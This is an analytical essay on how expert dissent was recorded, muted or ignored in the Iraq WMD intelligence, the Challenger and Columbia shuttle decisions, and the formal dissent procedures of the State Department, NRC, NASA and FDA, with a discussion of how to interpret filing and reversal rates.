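| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies find "compelling evidence" of uranium enrichment. The Energy Department and INR disagree about the tubes, and INR gives reasons. | Most specialists think the tubes are for centrifuges, "but some believe" they are for conventional weapons. |
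| Drones | One type is "probably intended" to deliver biological agents. The Air Force's intelligence director disagrees, because its small size suggests reconnaissance. | "Most analysts believe" that it is probably for delivering biological agents. |
| Chemical weapons | "We have little specific information", but Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons of agent and possibly 500. | Iraq probably has "a few hundred metric tons". |

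The white paper mentions disagreement about the tubes and the drones but does not name the dissenters or explain their views. This matters because the dissenters were unusually well qualified, and someone who reads that "most analysts" hold a view will tend to assume that the better experts are in the majority. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the differences and reported in 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee complained that readers could not learn that the agency mainly responsible for technical analysis of drones had rejected the judgement about them.

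The white paper also contains the sentence "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". INR could barely have accepted this, since it thought Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but the sentence omits the fact that INR saw no persuasive evidence of a coherent programme to build them.

No agency dissented on the chemical stocks, but the white paper dropped the agencies' admission of how little they knew about them. Its body still gives the range of 100 to 500 tons. It also acknowledges that specific information about many of the programmes "is yet to be uncovered", but attributes this to Iraqi concealment, which makes the lack of evidence look like a further sign of guilt.

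Committee staff asked why phrases such as "we assess" had disappeared as well. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials told them that the paper was supposed to represent the whole government and that they had made the change "purely for stylistic reasons". The drafters had also added "potentially against the US Homeland" to a sentence about biological attacks. The committee asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and the official who had overseen the estimate who was responsible for the addition, but neither knew. After a year of investigation, with access to the witnesses, the committee had not established how the two texts came to differ.

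Part of the explanation is that the white paper began as a separate document from the estimate. The White House's National Security Council asked for it in May 2002, and the National Security Archive points to a draft from July, months before the estimate existed. Officials later merged the draft with declassified parts of the estimate, so some dissents may have been missing from the start rather than deleted. The archive's analysts think the sequence suggests that the publicity came first and the intelligence then conformed to it. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, found it significant that the changes all "broke" towards a more dangerous picture. Carelessness would probably have produced some changes in the other direction, but this is weak evidence about anyone's motive.

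Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before they voted. The public had to wait until July 2003, four months after the invasion, when the White House released extracts that included the dissents. An appendix published by the Parliament of Australia reproduces the extracts and underlines every passage missing from the white paper. Some later reports within the government also omitted INR's dissent, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

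After the invasion, American investigators found neither stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons nor a revived nuclear programme. INR had come closest on the nuclear question, while the Energy Department had been right about the tubes but wrong about the programme. The estimate was just as wrong about chemical and biological stocks, but its key judgments include no dissent on them, because every agency shared the mistake and careful recording of disagreement could not protect against it.

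### Brian Jones and the British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on Iraq on 24 September 2002, drawing on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. Brian Jones led the analysts of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the Defence Intelligence Staff. In *There was a lack of substantive evidence*, he wrote that all the experts there wanted careful caveats on the claim that Iraq possessed chemical or biological weapons. They learned that other intelligence resolved their reservations but was too sensitive for them to see. Only the staff's two most senior members would have access to it.

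Jones set out his remaining reservations in a written minute to his superiors on 19 September. He could not argue against evidence he was not allowed to read. A historian who later found only the minute might reasonably have concluded that better-informed people had overruled him.

The first investigations of the dispute reached much the same conclusion. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported in September 2003 that it had seen the secret intelligence and understood why the head of Defence Intelligence had sided against his analysts. Lord Hutton, who investigated the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, found that senior intelligence officials had considered Jones's concerns and not acted on them. He also noted that Jones's section had objected to how strongly the drafters worded the dossier's best-known claim, that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes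 of an order, but had not wanted the claim removed.

The Butler Review, a committee of senior politicians and former officials that reported in July 2004, examined the secret report more closely. According to The Independent, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had told the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, 12 days before publication that the report's new source "remained unproven". MI6 later withdrew the report. Blair and his defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, learned of the withdrawal only through Butler's work, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a chapter of the later Iraq Inquiry's report.

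Butler concluded that the report "must now be treated as unsafe" and that it had been wrong not to show it to Jones's experts, who could have judged its credibility. His committee also called it "a serious weakness" that the dossier lacked the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of its intelligence (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy). Jones's minute recorded his dissent, but it took an investigator who could check the evidence used against him to show that he had received a poor answer.

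### Analytic standards since Iraq

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, now has a written rule about disagreement among analysts. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a 2007 version, requires that significant differences in analytic judgement, such as between two agencies, "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who use the intelligence. An ombuds, an independent official who handles complaints in confidence, can look into claims of bias or political pressure, but analysts outside ODNI normally have to try their own agency's procedures first.

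The rule would have covered the classified 2002 estimate, which met it anyway. It might not have changed the white paper, because the directive does not require drafters to name the dissenting agency or give its reasons, and it has no specific provision for public versions of secret documents. A drafter could argue that "some believe" is enough to bring a difference to the reader's attention.

The text seems to have remained in place through the changes in US intelligence since January 2025. Its later amendments deal with the ombuds and annual training for analysts. In April 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive, under a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' separate list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no newer version in July.

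Practice has changed more. In May 2025 the government released an assessment by the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates. The assessment contradicted the administration's claims about links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Within days, according to Just Security, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her deputy chief of staff accused council officials of "politicizing intelligence". A former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council under both Biden and Trump wrote in Lawfare that the government had also revoked security clearances for dissent. The directive still asks analysts to report their disagreements, but they now have more reason to worry about the consequences of doing so.

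### Challenger: the teleconference

The Rogers Commission had to reconstruct an argument about the Challenger launch that had taken place mostly by telephone. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch time the next morning. Robert Ebeling, an engineer at Morton Thiokol in Utah, heard the forecast and called his colleagues together. In an early call that evening, Judson Lovingood of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, took Thiokol's concerns seriously enough to recommend telling Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the commission that he had decided not to.

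The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold made the O-rings harder and slower to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. His best evidence was a launch at 53°F a year earlier, after which he had found black soot and grease between the seals along a 110-degree arc of the joint. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal during a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that there had been much less of it. When asked to put a number on the risk, he said that he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

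Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then presented the written recommendation not to launch below 53 degrees. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He admitted to the commission he might have said something about having to wait until April.

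Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the line stayed on mute for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for delay. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves.

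Lund's explanation to the commission is probably the most useful part of the testimony. He said that contractors normally had to prove to Marshall that they were ready to fly, but that night Thiokol had tried to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. He did not notice until days later that the burden of proof had switched. Mason said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. He pointed to tests in which Thiokol had cut pieces an eighth of an inch deep out of O-rings, and the rings had still sealed.

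When the line reopened, Kilminster read out reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA managers had not heard the argument in Utah, so they could take the silence for agreement. Boisjoly testified that he had already had his say and thought managers were entitled to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had argued with Mulloy during the break and argued with him again after the call. But Hardy had understood McDonald's earlier remark about the back-up seal as support for launching. McDonald told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. They answered that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

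Late that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. At about 5 a.m., they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the engineers had resolved it. Lucas testified that he knew some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53 degrees. But he had also seen a fax, signed by Kilminster, recommending the launch. The engineers' original advice was also in writing, on the charts for the evening call, but Lucas saw the fax that replaced it. He told nobody higher up because, he said, he was not part of that reporting chain.

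The commission believed that better-informed officials would not have launched. This belief rests partly on what those officials said after seven people had died, when few would have admitted that they would have launched anyway. Hardy's position is stronger evidence because several people heard him take it on the night of the decision. NASA's managers had good reason to believe that a contractor that maintained its objection would stop the launch.

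### Columbia: requests for pictures

During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing. The shuttle's designors had once regarded such foam as a serious danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* notes that parts of the heat shield were so fragile that lightly pressing a thumbnail into them left a mark. But shuttles kept returning safely with foam damage, and over the years NASA came to treat it mainly as a repair issue.

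Engineers who saw the launch film wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager with a Top Secret clearance, to try to get them. This was the first of three separate requests, according to Spaceflight Now, which based its account on the board's report. Another came through Rodney Rocha, an engineer at the Johnson Space Center in Houston who helped lead the team assessing the damage.

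Two weeks before the board reported, Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, wrote that the leader of the mission management team had known nothing of the three requests. They added that NASA had withdrawn one request and that a top official at its headquarters had turned down outside help. The board's account differs slightly. Linda Ham, the team's leader, heard that someone wanted pictures and asked several colleagues who needed them. She checked whether the request had come through the right channel, found no formal requirement, and stopped the effort without asking Rocha's team or finding out why anyone had made the request.

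On 22 January, Rocha drafted an e-mail to more than a dozen NASA officials, calling the refusal to seek pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He never sent it. A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that Rocha gave a printout to a supervisor instead, and apparently did not send it more widely because of its tone. Rocha told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Investigators recovered the draft, but most of its intended readers did not see it while it could still have affected the decision.

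Without pictures, Rocha's team had to estimate the damage with a computer model based on tests with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The analysts presented the uncertainties in their estimate to engineering managers. The mission management team heard only a short oral summary, with the conclusion that the foam was not a threat to the flight. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

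The board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists the earliest as an e-mail from Rocha, four days into the mission, asking whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing. He received no answer. Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The board later had NASA study a rescue by a second shuttle, and found that it would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognised the damage within the first week or so.

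### Where each objection stopped

The dissent over Iraq was recorded in writing with its reasons and an agency's name, and it reached the people entitled to read the estimate. It lost its force when officials prepared the public version. At Challenger, the engineers gave their advice directly to NASA's booster managers, but the telephone line was muted when they continued to object, and the managers reported the question as settled. At Columbia, the request for pictures went through informal channels, and the bluntest version of the argument stayed in a draft.

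These cases needed different remedies. A rule requiring public summaries to name dissenting agencies and state their reasons would have changed the white paper, but the Thiokol decision had no public summary. In that case, it might have been enough for Kilminster's fax to list the engineers who still disagreed, or for Reinartz to ask Boisjoly by name instead of asking everyone on the line. Rocha needed a way to take his request past his own managers without seeming insubordinate, which NASA's later rule on dissent is meant to provide.

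### Reading backwards from the disaster

Inquiries start with a known failure and look for the people who predicted it. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, also warned that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch. NASA's managers heard a version of this warning and went ahead. Ice did not destroy Challenger, and few people remember Rockwell's objection. Hardy testified that the O-ring argument was not unlike the discussions before many earlier flights. If he was right, engineers had raised serious worries before other launches, managers had overruled them, and the shuttle had returned safely, but no commission looked for those cases.

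In the commission's interpretation, managers knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to tell their superiors. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, acknowledges that this view "has dominated discourse about Challenger". The commission blamed Thiokol's reversal on the company's wish "to accommodate a major customer".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers the main alternative account. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concludes that managers largely followed the safety rules, though Vaughan began her research expecting to find that they had broken them under pressure. In her account, whenever a flight returned with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers at Thiokol and Marshall examined them, found reasons to think the damage was within a safe margin, and formally accepted it. They then judged the next damage against what they had already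 accepted, and by January 1986 most of the people responsible for the O-rings no longer saw damage as a warning. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

Some of the testimony fits her account well. Boisjoly told the commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal conditions. Even after the accident, Mulloy insisted that he had had no reason to tell Aldrich, because the launch broke no written temperature limit for the joint and his level of management had resolved the issue. Aldrich found that the booster project had not logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so he never learned of it through the anomaly-tracking system.

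Vaughan also takes seriously NASA's complaint that the engineers' argument was weak. NASA officials told the commission that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. As the engineers presented them, they arguably didn't, since soot had escaped at both 53 and 75 degrees. But that comparison left out the flights without damage, which the commission included in its later analysis. All four flights with joints at 63 degrees or colder had heat damage or soot in the O-ring joints, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 10,626, about one in 300. This understates the odds of a chance result, because the analysts chose the 63-degree cutoff after seeing the data. Even so, the engineers had better evidence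 than they presented that night.

Her account does less to explain why Marshall's managers kept so much to themselves. For six flights in a row, Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint imposed because of O-ring damage, and neither Aldrich nor his superior knew the constraint existed. The commission thought Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. Normalisation can explain why Mulloy thought each waiver was safe, but it less easily explains why he didn't mention the waivers.

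Which account is right affects what a dissent procedure should require. A duty to report serious problems gives investigators something to enforce when managers conceal warnings they know to be serious. But managers who honestly believe a question is closed will not think the duty applies to them, so Mulloy could have obeyed a rule to report every serious unresolved problem and still have said nothing to Aldrich. A rule that sent every engineer's standing objection upwards, whatever his manager thought of it, would have covered both cases.

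The Columbia accident is a partial test of whether bad judgement by a few people at Marshall explains Challenger. After Challenger, NASA replaced managers and redesigned the joint, yet 17 years later it had come to accept foam damage much as it had once accepted O-ring damage. The Columbia board, which had taken evidence from Vaughan, drew this parallel itself. The judgement of a few people at Marshall cannot explain why the same thing happened again under different managers and with a different part of the shuttle.

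## What the records of formal dissent procedures show

The State Department opened its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War, and the NRC set up its procedure after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. NASA adopted a written rule on dissent after the loss of Columbia, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a procedure for its drug reviewers in 2004. Unlike inquiries, these procedures also collect objections in years when nothing goes wrong, so their files should include mistaken dissents as well as correct ones.

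| | State Department | NRC | NASA | FDA drug reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | US-citizen employees | Employees and contractors | Members of a project team | Scientific staff |
| Who receives it | Policy planning staff, then the Secretary and a few senior officials | A panel of at least three | The next level of management, with notice to the level above | The drug centre's leaders |
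| Time for an answer | 30 to 60 working days | Since March 2026, a target of 11 to 21 business days | No fixed number of days | About two months in the eteplirsen appeal |
| Who rules | Nobody | A senior official | The manager who receives it | The centre's director |
| Appeal | None | Yes | Up to the head of NASA | To the commissioner |
| Anonymity | Identity kept confidential | A surrogate may act for the filer | No, both sides sign a joint paper | Filer named in the eteplirsen appeal |
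| What becomes public | Old messages, on request | Some case files | Usually nothing | Disagreements over newly approved drugs |

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In February 1971 the State Department told its officers they could submit dissenting statements, but did not say who should receive them. Instructions followed in November. The chairperson of the Open Forum, a group of younger officers who brought new ideas to the Secretary, complained that nobody had to act on a dissent. The department responded in April 1972 by making the policy planning staff responsible for distributing and answering the messages (Berndt and Holzer, *The State Department Dissent Channel*).

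The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) describes how the department handles a dissent message. The planning staff acknowledge the message within two working days and send it to the Secretary, the deputy secretary, the under secretary for political affairs and the Open Forum's chair. The message's author can ask for a wider or narrower distribution. The Open Forum also has to clear the reply.

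The State Department's *2 FAM 070 Dissent Channel* (1998) opened the channel to all US-citizen employees. That excludes the local staff whom embassies hire, many of whom know the country better than the diplomats who rotate through it. According to the Congressional Research Service, there were about 50,400 local staff in 2017, or two-thirds of the workforce.

Diplomats are supposed to try other routes before using the Dissent Channel. When one office objects to another's proposal, State Department rules require the proposing office to show the objector's memorandum to the superior who will decide, so the superior sees the objection while the decision is still open. Berndt and Holzer write that most dissent happens in routine memos and meetings, so the channel's files hold only a small part of the department's disagreements.

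An often-quoted count of 123 messages sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel from 1971 to 2011 is almost certainly too low. The Congressional Research Service cites internal sources for more than 200 by 1995. Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, counted 404 in its retired files from 1972 to 2017, or almost nine a year. Even that rate is low, since about 25,000 employees were eligible to file in 2017, which works out to roughly one message a year for every 2,800 of them.

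The number of messages is also a poor measure of how many people dissented. About 1,000 people signed the 2017 message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. In the late 1970s, according to POGO, a single employee accounted for part of a surge in filings.

The Congressional Research Service concluded that dissent messages may rarely affect policy. Its main exception is a 1992 message on Bosnia that some credit with helping bring about the Dayton peace accords three years later. Berndt and Holzer say that messages have prompted reviews and changed timetables, but their recent examples are classified, so outsiders cannot check them, and Holzer helped run the channel. The Congressional Research Service, however, could examine only the few messages that had become public. Several of these had been leaked and concerned policies to which a president was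 already committed. Messages on smaller questions, which nobody leaks, may have more effect.

The rules forbid reprisals, and at an embassy the ambassador is responsible for protecting authors. This protection fails when the dissent is about the ambassador. In 1994, four diplomats in Dublin objected to Ambassador Jean Kennedy Smith's support for a US visa for Gerry Adams, the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. She then gave two of them damaging appraisals. The department's inspector general investigated for a year and found "inescapable evidence" that she had retaliated.

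Confidentiality can prevent authors from getting copies of their own dissents. Wayne Merry, who sent a dissent from Russia in 1994, later asked for a copy. The department refused in 2003, arguing that releasing it even to him would discourage others from using the channel. A 2016 law stopped agencies from using this kind of exemption for papers more than 25 years old, and the department has since released many early messages.

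### The Kabul cable

On 13 July 2021, 23 US embassy staff in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn Secretary of State Antony Blinken that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They urged the department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked for the United States. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. The channel's ordinary deadline allowed the department to reply as late as October, and even 30 working days would have run until 24 August.

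Blinken told senators that year that he had factored what he read into his thinking and actions. The cable's effect is hard to determine. The White House announced an operation to fly out Afghan applicants on 14 July, the day after the cable, so officials must have been planning it already. A researcher would need the department's reply and the drafts of its evacuation plans to see whether the dissenters sped up the later stages.

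Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed the cable in March 2023. The department offered a briefing and a summary, and argued that handing over the text would discourage future dissent. An ambassador wrote in Just Security that releasing it with redactions would help hold the department to account. After McCaul threatened to have Blinken held in contempt of Congress, the department let him and the committee's senior Democrat read the cable with the names removed, and later let other members read it too.

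Committee staff also questioned Salman Ahmed, the head of the policy planning staff. The transcript, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024), opens with a warning that no House or committee rule required committee staff to keep the interview confidential. The compromise over the cable protected the signatories' names, but it let people other than the department's leaders read the cable, despite the expectation that only those leaders would.

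### The channel since 2025

In 2025 employees used the channel to oppose the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. The *Foreign Service Journal*'s January-February 2026 issue credits their cable with prompting congressional inquiries, but the administration closed the agency anyway. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, gave an award to ten of the employees who wrote the cable. One of them, Andrea Capellán, said that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the cable's existence. Because there was no public register of filings, outsiders could not independently check such a denial.

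The dissent channel remains in the State Department manual, which exempts views sent through it from the review that applies to employees' public statements. But new staff no longer hear about the channel during orientation, according to AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, which relays a New York Times report. A separate AlterNet article cites Politico's finding that promotion reviews now include whether an official has shown "fidelity" to the administration's goals. If these second-hand claims are right, newcomers are less likely to know about the channel and established diplomats risk more by using it.

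The union surveyed 6,400 active-duty members in August and September 2026, and 1,061 replied, about one in six. According to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026), 74% of respondents ranked political interference among the three most urgent problems facing the service. The Straits Times reported in *US diplomats warn Trump's policies straining ties with allies* that some respondents said their dispatches had to reflect Washington's political views, which made it harder to send unwelcome news. The department dismissed the respondents as "disgruntled employees". The survey is good evidence that several hundred diplomats see a problem, but weaker evidence about the service as a whole, because few members replied and unhappy ones had more reason to do so.

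### Two routes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

NRC staff can object before or after the agency takes a position. Non-concurrence is for documents still under review. According to the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, an employee can use it if she has a role in creating or reviewing the document. She puts her reasons in writing, and managers must respond before they sign. A Differing Professional Opinion challenges an established position. The NRC (2015) directive let contractors use this process and applied it to legal and policy disputes as well as technical ones.

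Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used two of the NRC's formal dissent procedures. The plant's owner had studied several nearby faults, and Peck believed the results showed that an earthquake could shake the reactors harder than their operating licence allowed for. In January 2012 he refused to concur in an inspection report on the matter. In July 2013 he filed a Differing Professional Opinion, arguing that the plant should not run until the NRC had resolved the discrepancy.

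A panel examined Peck's case, and the official in charge of reactor regulation ruled against him in May 2014. The agency answered that engineers had already assessed the plant against a stronger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri. Peck replied that the licence did not allow this substitution. He appealed to the NRC's top staff official, who rejected the appeal in September 2014. The reactors had kept running, but the agency then published the file, so outsiders could compare his argument with the agency's reply and judge whether the licence allowed the substitution.

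The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that a dissenter's nominee on the panel can't outvote the other members. In the 2017 case it describes, staff objected to the NRC's approval of a reactor owner's requests. The panel reported on 5 June, the deciding official ruled on 28 June, and the NRC published the file on 21 July.

The procedures produce few cases. In *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the two routes about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions. The agency has fewer than 3,000 employees, so ten cases a year would be about one for every 300 of them, roughly nine times the State Department's rate. The rates are a poor measure of how unhappy each agency's staff are, because NRC staff routinely sign documents and can refuse to,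 whereas a diplomat has to write a dissent from scratch and address it to the Secretary of State.

The NRC has been trying to speed up the procedures. A revised directive (NRC, 2023) introduced a rapid route and let deputy office directors issue rulings. Changes in March 2026 went much further. Non-concurrences used to take 59 business days, and the NRC now aims for 11 to 15. It also cut the target for Differing Professional Opinions from 135 business days, which it had not always met, to between 11 and 21. By comparison, Peck waited more than ten months for his first ruling.

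King says the reviews will be just as thorough, because staff will work on them full time instead of fitting them around other duties. The evidence so far is two trial non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Neither tested the new timetable for a Differing Professional Opinion. A faster ruling is valuable if it comes before a licence takes effect, and a filer may be more willing to start a dispute that lasts three weeks than one that lasts a year. But it is hard to see how a panel could work through conflicting seismic studies in 21 business days.

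Under the new rules, the NRC also ranks each objection by its importance to safety and devotes more resources to those that rank high. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing, called for a similar approach. Ranking is reasonable for minor complaints, but some dissents are disputes about how much an issue matters. Before January 1986, NASA's booster managers would probably have given O-ring erosion a low rank. The NRC will also avoid spending new resources on an issue it has already addressed. This saves time, but a repeated complaint may come with new evidence, as the Thiokol engineers' complaint did after one more cold flight.

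Some people who know the NRC well already thought its dissent procedures needed improvement. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop where former commissioners, senior leaders and staff spent part of one of the four sessions on how to improve them.

### NASA and the Starliner capsule

Under NASA's rule, a team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint paper, which goes to a manager at the next level, with notice to the level above. The manager's decision becomes part of the project's record, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. Engineering, safety and medical specialists also have reporting lines that don't run through the project manager.

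A dispute over Boeing's Starliner capsule tested these arrangements in 2024. In June the capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on what was planned as a short test flight. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and it leaked helium. For two months, engineers argued about whether the thrusters were reliable enough to bring the crew home. Boeing was confident they were. NASA's specialists disagreed with one another, and managers said so at press briefings in August. On 24 August NASA decided to send the capsule back empty. It landed safely two weeks later, and the astronauts came home on another spacecraft the following March.

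Unlike the Thiokol engineers, the sceptics prevailed here, and NASA's managers did not make them prove that the thrusters would fail. Even so, an investigation that NASA published in February 2026 described arguments over the crew's return that had turned into shouting. Some people told the investigators that managers had dismissed input that did not fit the result the managers wanted. The administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the leadership failures troubled him more than the hardware faults.

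NASA reached a cautious decision through a process that some participants found hostile. Most of the argument took place in ordinary reviews, so a count of formal dissents would miss it. The safe landing is only weak evidence that Boeing was right about the thrusters.

### Published rulings at the Food and Drug Administration

In 2016 FDA staff had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys boys' muscles because their bodies make almost none of a protein called dystrophin. The drug's maker, Sarepta, relied mainly on a trial with 12 patients, in which only four took a placebo, and only for the first 24 weeks. In a later study, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks.

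The law allows accelerated approval if a drug changes something that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The reviewers thought the rise was too small to meet this standard, but Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, thought it was enough, given how serious the disease was and how little else could be done. She decided in July to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had sided with the reviewers, appealed. He called eteplirsen a "scientifically elegant placebo" and warned that approving it would lower the standard for other drugs. He also objected that Woodcock had become involved so early that staff believed the outcome was settled.

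A board chaired by Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, examined how the centre had handled the dispute. Borio herself doubted the evidence for the drug. In September the commissioner, Robert Califf, let the approval stand. In his memorandum he deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority, so he addressed who should decide more directly than whether the drug worked. On a smaller point, Califf agreed with Unger that a published paper on the trial was misleading, and said that its authors should probably retract it.

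The FDA published all of this with the approval. A 2007 law requires the agency to post its reviews of newly approved types of drugs, including disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Doctors and insurers could read the case against eteplirsen when deciding whether to prescribe or pay for it. The law covers only approvals, so if a reviewer supports a drug that the agency rejects, there may be no public record of the dissent.

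The 2025 decisions on Covid-19 vaccines were overrides in the other direction. Reviewers recommended approving new vaccines from Novavax and Moderna for everyone aged 12 and over. Vinay Prasad, who headed the centre responsible for vaccines, limited both vaccines to people aged 65 and over and to younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. He thought the benefit to healthy younger people was uncertain after so many had been infected. The FDA posted his memoranda along with the staff reviews within weeks.

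Woodcock and Prasad both overruled their reviewers, but she accepted weaker evidence than they wanted, while he asked for stronger evidence than they thought necessary. Someone who thinks reviewers are generally too strict or too lenient would approve of one decision and disapprove of the other. A tally of overrides would count the two cases the same way, but readers can see the difference in the published reasons.

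### Reading filing and reversal rates

The number of filings depends on how many serious disagreements arise, how many people involved know the procedure, and how many of those are willing to use it. Suppose one agency has 12 serious disagreements in a year and three-quarters of them lead to a filing, while another has 90 and one in ten leads to a filing. Both report nine filings, but the first has three unrecorded disagreements and the second has 81.

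A change over time is only slightly easier to interpret. By one count, filings in the Dissent Channel fell from 15 in 1981 to five in 1982, and some diplomats said this was because the Reagan administration did not welcome dissent. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a fall at least that steep would happen by chance about once in 50 times. That estimate assumes that each message was independent, which might not hold if one person wrote several of them. Hostility also does not always reduce filings. In January 2017 the White House press secretary responded to the travel-ban dissent with what The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* calls "a thinly veiled threat", yet that dissent attracted more signatures than any other. People may feel safer signing with a thousand colleagues than alone.

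Reversal rates can also be misleadingly high when staff are afraid to file objections. Suppose that staff at each of two agencies have ten strong objections and 40 weak ones, and that each agency would uphold six of the strong ones and four of the weak ones. At the first agency, staff feel free to file all 50, so it upholds ten, or 20%. At the second, staff are afraid and file only the ten strong ones, so it upholds six, or 60%. The second agency looks three times as responsive, even though both judge objections equally well. Reversal rates leave out objections that led managers to rewrite a document before anyone ruled, as well as partial successes such as Unger's.

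An anonymous staff survey could show whether people don't file dissents because they are content, don't know how, or are afraid. It would ask each person whether she had seriously disagreed with a decision in the past year, whether she knew how to file a dissent and, if she hadn't filed one, why. The US government cancelled its main staff survey in 2025, for the first time since the survey began in 2002. In a substitute survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, only 22.5% of federal employees were confident they could report suspected wrongdoing without retaliation, according to Military Times' *DOD civilian satisfaction scores drop sharply in independent 2025 survey* (2026). The Foreign Service Journal's *May-June 2026* (2026) issue reports that the State Department scored 20.1 out of 100 on engagement and satisfaction. These results suggest widespread fear, but the question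 was about wrongdoing, and someone might expect punishment for accusing her manager of fraud but not for disputing his forecast.

Personnel records would help test whether the fear is justified. A researcher could compare the later appraisals and promotions of people who filed with those of colleagues with the same grade and similar earlier ratings. Filers might differ in ways the records do not show, such as being more argumentative, but a large gap would be worth investigating. In the Dublin case, the inspector general had to establish retaliation from individual appraisals, and doing so for one embassy took a year.

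An agency may reject objections because they are weak or because it doesn't listen to dissent, and finding out which requires an independent judgment of the objections. Outside experts with the necessary clearances could read a random sample, with the rulings removed, and say which objections they would have upheld. If they agreed with most of the agency's rejections, the objections were probably weak. If they would have upheld many more, the agency is rejecting objections it should uphold, which can't be detected from its own figures. The experts should not know how events turned out, or they will favour the objections that proved right.

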